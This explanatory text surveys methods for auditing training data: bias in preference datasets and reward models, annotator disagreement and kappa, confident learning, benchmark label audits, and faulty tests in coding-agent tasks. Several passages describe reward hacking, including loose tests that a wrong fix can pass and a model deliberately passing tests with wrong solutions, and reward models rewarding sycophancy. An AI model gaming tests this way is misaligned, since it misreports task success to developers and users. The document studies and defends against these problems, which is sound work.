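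In the simplest audit, the auditor measures a candidate feature, such as length, in both answers of every pair. The auditor then keeps the pairs that differ on the feature and calculates how often people chose the answer with more of it. A result near 50% means there is no overall link between the feature and people's choices.

*BA-DPO* (2026) applies this to MultiPref, a preference dataset with 30,847 judgments after ties were removed. In 58.7% of the judgments, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of those. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon.

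These counts don't show that anyone chose an answer for its length, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, warns that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference. Some users may not read both answers carefully, and a model's speed can also affect their votes.

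#### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate each feature by rewriting answers. They tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), using 100 questions for each:

1. A language model answers the question.
2. It rewrites the answer to exaggerate one feature, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases.
3. It rewrites that version again to take the feature back out. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so comparing two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original.
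4. A reward model scores both versions, and three people judge which is better.

The audit measures skew, which is how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, which is how often the model disagrees with the majority of the three people.

Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

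People liked the lists about as much as the reward models did, which preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. Without the human judgments, the 89.5% rate would have looked like a severe bias. Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. Reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but made a different choice in about 40% of the pairs.

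To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For structure and sycophancy it rose by about four points, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did. It therefore seems wise to correct only the features on which models and people differ.

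The tests used short English exchanges and artificial rewrites, some of them extreme, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary differences in style. The order of the answers can also distort such a test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a set of 50 pairs in which the formatted answer always came first, so a model that tended to pick the first answer would have appeared to pick answers for their formatting. The researchers ran the pairs again in reverse order and averaged the results.

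#### Finding features nobody thought to test

Both of these audits can find only what the auditor already suspects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract the features from the data instead:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns, in this case, 32 features and describes each pair using about four of them.
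3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the feature in words.
4. Have a second language model apply the description to 300 other pairs. Discard the feature if the two don't match significantly.
5. Estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted human choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, so the features captured much, but not all, of the predictable pattern. In a dataset where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

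The most worrying result came from LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples, the refusal was correct and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, then trained a small reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its other abilities did not get measurably worse.

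Another finding, from the Community Alignment dataset, shows why people should read the examples before they act on a feature. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. Apparently, the answers had brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. A reward model could still learn to mark down the subject everywhere, even when it is relevant.

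Datasets also contradicted each other. Flippant jokes helped an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on opposing preferences without realising it.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to compress the data into a list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did. It also found the unsafe votes, which the principles did not cover.

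#### Predicting what training will change

A feature in the data matters only if the model learns it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns the features in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. They extracted features from the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and used the preferred and rejected answers to predict which features would become more or less common. Then they trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after.

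Predictions for features across the whole dataset matched the changes closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions for particular kinds of question were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used questions from Dolci, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for questions from other sources.

The audit found that Dolci contained examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after training. It also became more likely to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics. A developer could have caught both problems before training.

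One remedy they tested was to subtract a multiple of the unwanted feature's score from the reward. This worked well for habits such as bold text, emojis and tables, generally without loss of accuracy. But removing a feature can remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues, who found that two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects training pressure towards other biases.

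### Who decides what the real target is?

Obermeyer and colleagues had separate information about illness, so they could show that cost was a poor label. Audits of preference data often lack a separate measure like this. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human choices as their standard, and so does *BiasReducer* (2026), which tests reward models on cases where people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Such tests can show that a reward model exaggerates human tastes, but not that those tastes are a good guide to quality.

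In the LMArena case, Movva and colleagues overruled the voters. That seems right when the winning answer is dangerous, but they couldn't have inferred it from the votes. They had to decide that safety mattered more than what users preferred.

Even the hospital case required this kind of judgment. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it reliably measures how much care people use. On this view, cost fails for an ethical reason, because it is an inadequate stand-in for need when access to care is unequal. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money. If that were its only purpose, future cost would be much closer to the real target. Statistics can show who loses out under each label, but they can't establish the programme's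 purpose.

The bank would face the same question if it used repayment records instead of officers' decisions. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that discrimination by employers can make it harder for a disabled person to repay a loan. Repayment may therefore be the right target for predicting losses but a poor measure of how responsible a borrower is.

Auditors who lack a perfect measure can compare several imperfect ones. The hospital audit compared chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results, and all of them showed a gap in the same direction. Such agreement is most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses, but these partly share one, because a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood test. Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care leads to missed diagnoses in medical data. Missed diagnoses would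 make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap was probably larger than the one the audit found.

The same approach could help with preferences. If longer answers win more votes but are no more accurate and don't help users finish their tasks, voters are probably mistaking length for quality. If longer answers do better on all three measures, penalising length would be a mistake. When the measures conflict, someone still has to decide how much each should count.

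The bank could compare officers' decisions with defaults, late payments and a second officer's opinion. Only the second opinion is available for applicants the bank refused, and the second officer may share the first one's prejudices.

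## Finding wrong and inconsistent labels

If the bank asks a second officer to decide some past applications again, her decisions will sometimes differ from the recorded ones. The bank then needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement among annotators, the people or models that assign labels. Their examples come from judging whether an AI system's answers are safe, but the same causes apply to loans:

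| Cause | In safety labels | In the bank's records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone asked to judge only the answer also judges the user's question | A clerk enters an approval as a refusal | Better training and checking |
| Unclear instructions | A rule against "offensive language" doesn't cover quoting it in a lesson | The lending manual doesn't say whether seasonal income counts | Clarify the rule, then relabel |
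| Real disagreement | People with different backgrounds differ on what is harmful | Officers differ on whether to forgive one missed payment | Decide whose views the labels should represent |

Developers usually settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote. This removes random mistakes, but it doesn't fix an unclear labeling rule and can erase a minority's view.

Wrong labels can be very common even in datasets that researchers rely on. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

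### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall mix of labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Say two officers decide the same 100 applications:

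| | Second officer approves | Second officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First officer approves | 60 | 10 |
| First officer refuses | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 applications, so pₒ is 0.80. Each approves 70%, so by chance they would both approve 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both refuse 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 payslips for forgery. They both call 92 genuine and one forged. The first reviewer alone calls another four forged, and the second alone calls another three. They agree 93% of the time, but kappa is only 0.19, because they would have agreed on 91% by chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern among three language models. The models agreed on most answers for one label because they nearly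 always marked it false, but they didn't agree on which answers to mark true.

A high kappa doesn't prove that labels are right, because if both officers learned the same mistaken rule, they can agree perfectly and be wrong every time. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives an example from RVL-CDIP, a standard dataset of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. The dataset contains placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labelled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements.

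According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a low kappa is often a sign of ambiguous instructions, unclear boundaries between categories or inconsistent reference labels. It doesn't show who is wrong, so someone has to read the items on which the annotators disagree.

#### When each item has only one label

Kappa requires two labels for each item, and most training data has only one. An auditor can instead look for similar items with different labels. In RVL-CDIP, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the documents reviewed under "budget" and 3.8% of those under "invoice". The dataset's creators never published a rule for cheques, so neither label was clearly wrong. Larson and Leach assigned them all to "budget", where they were more common.

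They also built a search for test pages that nearly duplicate pages in the training data. It converts each page into an embedding, finds the ten most similar candidates for each test page, and then compares the candidates' text and visual details more closely. On 1,472 pairs that the researchers had judged by hand, the search found 83% of the true matches, and every match it reported was genuine. The bank could use a similar search to find near-identical applications with opposite decisions. Such a pair shows an inconsistency but not which decision was wrong, and a document that nobody scanned may explain the difference.

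### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced confident learning in 2021, and it has become a standard way to search for label errors automatically. It compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the probability of each class for the items left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction. These probabilities are called out-of-sample, because the model that made them never saw the item's label.
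2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the model gives the class among items labelled with it.
3. Find each item's likely label, which is the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, take the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table of given labels against likely labels.
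5. Use the table to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag the items whose given and likely labels conflict most strongly.

Here is how it might work on eight of the bank's past decisions:

| Application | Recorded decision | Predicted probability of approval | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 0.95 | Approve |
| B | Approve | 0.90 | Approve |
| C | Approve | 0.80 | Approve |
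| D | Approve | 0.15 | Refuse |
| E | Refuse | 0.05 | Refuse |
| F | Refuse | 0.15 | Refuse |
| G | Refuse | 0.55 | None |
| H | Refuse | 0.85 | Approve |

The threshold for approval is the average probability of approval for A to D, 0.70. The threshold for refusal is the average probability of refusal for E to H, 0.60. Applications D and H each reach the threshold for the opposite decision, so the method flags them. G's probability of approval is 0.55, which is more than half but below 0.70, so the method doesn't flag it. Each class has its own threshold because a model may generally give lower probabilities for one class than another.

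In the table comparing given labels with likely labels, one of the four approvals looks wrong, and so does one of the three refusals that count. Applying these rates to all four approvals and all four refusals gives an estimate of 2.3 wrong labels out of eight, or 29%.

The model has learned what officers usually do, so we know only that D and H depart from the bank's usual practice. If officers routinely refused good applicants from one district, the model would predict those refusals and the method would not flag them.

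#### What it missed in RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach could measure how much confident learning misses, because their team had checked every document by hand. Seven undergraduate volunteers did the checking over about two years, using written criteria for each category, and the project lead reviewed every label they marked as wrong or unsure. Agreement among annotators on a sample of 1,500 documents was 0.74, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

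About 10.5% of the 400,000 labels were wrong. Roughly half of these belonged to documents that fit none of the 16 categories. Other documents fit a different category better, and a few fit two categories equally well. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. When the team relabelled a letter, they changed it to "memo" 84% of the time.

The reviewers judged 4,719 of the 40,000 test-set labels (11.8%) to be wrong or doubtful. The researchers then ran confident learning with its default settings, using predictions from eleven different models. It estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong or doubtful labels, and 40% to 57% of its flags were correct. It found the fewest errors when it used the most accurate model's predictions. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label caught more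 of the wrong or doubtful labels (23.5% to 38.4%), with similar precision.

The method probably did poorly because the errors followed a pattern. If many memos are labeled "letter" in both the training and test data, a model learns to call such memos letters, and a better model learns this more thoroughly. Documents that fit no category don't explain the poor result, since the method was only slightly better at finding errors in documents that did fit one.

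Confident learning is still useful for deciding what to review first, because a flagged page was about four times as likely as a random page to have a bad label. A random sample is much safer for estimating the error rate. In earlier work, the researchers checked 16,000 training documents and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, not counting documents with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%.

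#### Mistaking rare for wrong

A detector may also flag correct labels in a rare class because the model is less confident about that class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 100 artificial data points, ten of them in the smaller class. An ordinary detector marked that whole class as suspicious.

Their solution is to calibrate the model first. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. They set aside some labelled items, measured how often the model was right at each confidence level, and adjusted its probabilities to match. Across 19 datasets, this stopped four detectors from removing a disproportionate number of rare-class items, and classifiers trained on the filtered data made better predictions. A few dozen calibration items were enough to help,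 and the benefit levelled off at around a hundred.

These experiments used simple linear classifiers, so the gains may differ for large models. The problem still matters for the bank, because if it has approved few market traders, an uncalibrated detector might discard those approvals, which would add to the harm that biased labels already do to some groups.

### Labels that strong models reject

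Another approach is to give the same items to many models and compare their answers with each item's label. If weak models tend to match a label and strong models don't, the label is suspect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates both students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the students' answers.

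They model the probability that a model matches an item's label as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve for P starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. The audit works as follows:

1. Estimate every model's ability from items on which better models generally do better.
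2. For each item, fit the curve with d fixed at 1, so that a strong enough model would always match the label.
3. Fit it again with d fixed at 0, so that a strong enough model would never match the label.
4. Calculate how well each curve explains the answers, using the average log-likelihood per model, and subtract the result for d = 1 from the result for d = 0. Flag the item if the difference is positive.

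For example, suppose 30 models answer a question. The label matches the answers of five of the ten weakest models, four of the middle ten and one of the ten strongest. The best-fitting rising curve is a flat line at one third, with an average log-likelihood of −0.64. A falling curve can follow the three groups closely and gives −0.56. The difference is about +0.07, so the audit flags the item.

Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks (standard tests for models) with about 21,000 items in total. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the label reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from using strong models at all. The method also needs a fairly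 large panel of models, since precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Some of the errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmarks. In many pairs in one benchmark, the "correct" answer was very short, while the "wrong" answer was detailed but contained a planted error. Other errors came from older datasets that nobody had rechecked.

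The main weakness of these results is that a language model, GPT-5.4, decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all strong models share. If they all favour detailed answers, they might mark a correct label on a short answer as wrong, and GPT-5.4 might agree.

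Strong models can also make the same mistake. The audit flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose labels experts had checked carefully. On these six, weak models seemed to guess, while strong models chose the same plausible answer. If the experts were right, all six were false alarms. Land and Bikel therefore send flagged items for review instead of relabeling them automatically.

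### Auditing a model that has memorised its errors

The methods so far need extra models, but sometimes a bank has only a finished model it bought and that model's training data. Wrong labels are then hard to find, because a model trained for long enough memorises them and predicts them as confidently as the right ones.

The label-swap audit, which Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, introduced, gets around this by looking at gradients. A gradient describes how each of a model's internal numbers would have to change to fit a label better. Once a model has memorised a label, the gradient becomes tiny, but its pattern across the model survives. The audit has five steps:

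1. For each training example, calculate the gradient for its recorded label in a few late layers of the model. Ignore plus and minus signs, and divide by the total so that only the pattern remains.
2. Average the patterns of all the examples in each class.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Give the example that class as its label and calculate its pattern again.
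5. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted its recorded class.

The pattern for a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" reflects both the picture and the label, so it matches neither the patterns for dogs nor those for cats. When the audit changes the label to "cat", the pattern matches those for the other cats.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on image classifiers that had memorised 99% to 100% of their wrong labels. Over 22 combinations of model and noisy labels, its mean AUC for telling wrong labels from right ones was 0.949. Other scores calculated from the finished model alone averaged between 0.73 and 0.89. In 11 of these settings, five of which had artificial random errors, they also ran confident learning:

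| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Further models to train | 4 | 0 |
| Time | About 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Share of flags that were right | 85% | 94% |
| Number of flags relative to the number of wrong labels | 93% | 74% |

The difference in AUC is too small to show which of the two is better. Confident learning did far better here than on RVL-CDIP, which suggests that its success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

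The label-swap audit is weaker where classes are easy to confuse. In one set of human labels, it caught 54% of errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of errors between related ones, such as two kinds of flower. It was also much less accurate on text, with a mean AUC of 0.723, although the other scores from the finished model averaged only 0.53 to 0.58. It would therefore miss many wrong labels in loan files used to train a language model. Nobody has reported a test on RVL-CDIP, but the audit would probably be poor at catching a consistent mistake there too, because it calculates each class's average pattern from the recorded labels.

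This method helps a bank keep its data private, because the bank can run the calculations itself and send an outside auditor only a few numbers per example (eight if the labels are "approve" and "refuse"). When Li and colleagues trained a system to reconstruct images from these numbers, its reconstructions were no better than the average image of the class.

### Language models as label checkers

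A language model can read a document and the labelling rules and judge whether the label fits. In recent tests, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people reviewed 127 benchmark questions that a model had got wrong and decided whether the model or the question was at fault. Pairs of people agreed on 87% to 92% of the questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84%. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people labelled errors in agents' trajectories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54 because most types of error were absent from most trajectories.

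Overall agreement can hide large differences between groups. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that GPT-5-mini matched human hate speech labels in 86% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful texts caught, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

Even 88% agreement is too low for automatic correction when errors are rare, for the same reason that the forgery detector raised mostly false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a model correctly judges 88% of the wrong labels and 88% of the right ones, nearly three quarters of the labels it changes would have been right already.

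Showing a model the existing label can make it miss errors. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) asked a team of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash to check product categories, half of which were wrong. With neutrally worded prompts, the agents found no errors, because they tended to confirm whatever label they saw. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to demand suspicion. Newer models may be less prone to this, but a simple precaution is to have the model label the item without seeing the existing label and then compare the two. People can be swayed in the same way, so *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's answer only after they had given their own. The model still caught labels that they had overlooked.

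#### Models make the same mistakes

A label can be wrong even when several models agree on it, because models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities, on about 5,000 judgments. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human label, so some of the gap may come from unwritten conventions among the human raters.

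*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking several models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between a model's repeated judgments of the same item in every setting it tested, so ten answers from one model provide much less information than ten independent judgments.

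The bank should also review some of the labels that its checker accepts, as well as those it rejects, because the checker and the annotators can make the same mistake. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 items on which the best models disagreed with the annotators, and many turned out to be the annotators' mistakes. The study didn't re-examine the items on which models and annotators agreed, so it would have missed any that both got wrong.

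#### Correcting the overall error rate

A small set of human judgments can correct a model's estimate of how many labels are wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In prediction-powered inference, the model judges a large set of labels, people and the model both judge a small random sample, and the analyst subtracts the model's average error on the sample from its estimate for the large set.

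Say a model marks 12% of the bank's labels as wrong. In a random sample of 500 labels, it marks 13% as wrong, while a careful human review finds 8%. The model overstates the rate by 5 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the labels is 12 − 5 = 7%.

An older method instead estimates how often the model misses bad labels and how often it rejects good ones, then uses both rates to estimate the true share of bad labels. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates in large samples, and that weighting the model's judgments by how informative they are can improve it further. None of these corrections identifies which labels are wrong. They also depend on the human reviewers being right, so they would carry over any prejudice the reviewers share.

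### When to keep the disagreement

Before correcting labels, the bank has to decide what they should represent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) distinguishes between matching an expert, a defined group of people and a range of perspectives. An expert can try to determine whether a payslip is forged, because that question has one right answer. But whether a message is offensive may depend on who reads it, so a single label would discard information.

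The Dawid–Skene statistical model estimates how often each annotator is wrong and gives more weight to reliable ones. This works well for accidental mistakes, but the model assumes that every item has one true label, so an annotator with a consistent minority view would look unreliable.

Oesterling and colleagues try to tell the causes apart by modelling each annotator separately. They used language models to list 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and identified which appear in each text. For each annotator, they then fitted a simple rule that treats a text as safe unless certain concepts appear. The rules predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. The rules for human annotators showed where people had read the instructions differently and where demographic groups had different priorities. These last two causes are often hard to separate, since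 clarifying a vague rule can mean choosing one group's values over another's.

A sensible policy is to correct a label if the annotator would withdraw it on a second look, and to rewrite the rule if annotators read it differently. If they still disagree after they agree on what the rule means, the dataset should keep each person's label. Developers can then train a model to predict the range of opinion, or choose a majority label later for a particular purpose. These items make poor test questions, because a model can give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. Land and Bikel suggest that the items may still be usable as training data, where the noise averages out over many examples.

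Two bank officers who disagree about a missed payment may both have a reasonable view of risk. If the bank keeps both decisions, the agent would learn that the case is borderline and should probably go to human review. But if one officer forgives missed payments mainly for applicants from wealthier districts, the bank shouldn't keep that pattern as a difference of opinion.

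## Finding faults in agent tasks, tests and trajectories

Each of the bank's past loan decisions has one label, but an agent's run can have several. The agent gets a task description, and an automatic test scores the result, usually as a pass or a fail. A model can train on that score. Sometimes people or other models also mark individual steps in the trajectory as right or wrong.

Developers often build coding tasks from the public history of software projects. Each task combines a project's code, an issue describing a problem, and the tests that the project's programmers wrote when they fixed it. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. Before accepting a task, developers normally check only that the original code fails the tests and that the programmers' solution, the reference fix, passes them. These checks don't show that every correct solution will pass or that every wrong one will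 fail.

### How a test can be wrong

Suppose the bank asks a coding agent to repair this function, which crashes when an applicant has no payslips:

```
def average_salary(payslips):
    return sum(payslips) / len(payslips)
```

According to the issue, the function should return 0 if the list is empty. A correct fix needs only one extra line to do this.

The test is too strict if it rejects correct fixes. Perhaps the original programmer put the extra line in a helper function called `safe_mean`, which the test calls directly. A correct fix then fails unless it happens to define a function with that name.

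The test is too loose if it accepts wrong fixes. For example, if it checks only that an empty list gives 0, an agent can pass by making the function always return 0. The bank would then record every applicant as having no income.

The effect on a model depends on how the model learns from scores. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

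Say the model makes eight correct attempts at the strict version, and two happen to use the name `safe_mean`. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The model learns to guess a name that nobody gave it. If no attempt uses the name, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With the loose test, training reinforces the fix that returns 0 for everyone as strongly as a correct one.

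*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from pandas, a data analysis library. The issue asked for a warning without giving its wording, but the test required the exact sentence the original programmers had written. All eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four of the others failed only because their wording differed.

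### OpenAI's audits of two test sets

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

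The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single problem, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

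OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so faults are probably much more common among them than in the whole set. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. It doesn't show how many of the other 362 are.

Faulty tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the test required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

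OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sets out the process:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a detail that the instructions leave open. A researcher then made the final judgement.
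3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis.

The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. The two groups disagreed most about loose tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these figures exclude any faults it missed.

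OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan then had a model try to pass the new version's tests with wrong solutions, and the model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Audits of training tasks

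Both of OpenAI's audits examined test sets, so their percentages say nothing direct about training data. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 coding tasks for training agents, as follows:

1. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each requirement in a task's tests with the issue. If either thinks that a requirement might reject a correct fix, they flag it.
2. For each flagged requirement, a coding agent writes a fix that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix on that point.
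3. The agent runs the tests. The task counts as faulty only if they reject a fix that the model considers reasonable.
4. If the models disagree, they review each other's fixes and debate the result.
5. The researchers try to repair a faulty task by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Otherwise they remove the task.

Of the 2,001 tasks with a verdict, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't ask for.

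Running the tests proves that they reject a particular fix, but deciding whether the fix was reasonable requires judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts. For 33, both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code determined the requirement. They did not both reach this conclusion for the other 12, so some of the models' flags are debatable.

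Faults were concentrated in tasks that seemed hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. Developers who treat unsolved tasks as the most challenging may be collecting faulty tasks.

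Loose tests were common too. Of 1,854 distinct fixes that passed the tests of audited tasks, 26.1% broke something that had worked before. This estimate is also uncertain, because when the two researchers checked 15 of these cases, one judged only 10 of them wrong and the other only 12.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 21,099 tasks from three other training collections. They dropped 3,238 because the tests wouldn't run or didn't fit the reference fix. For the other 17,861, an agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. A wrong fix passed in 5,351 tasks, or 30%. They kept 7,500 tasks and rewrote the issue in 1,233 of those.

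The audits used different collections and looked for different faults, so their rates don't measure the same thing. But the audits show that the usual check on the reference fix misses many faults.

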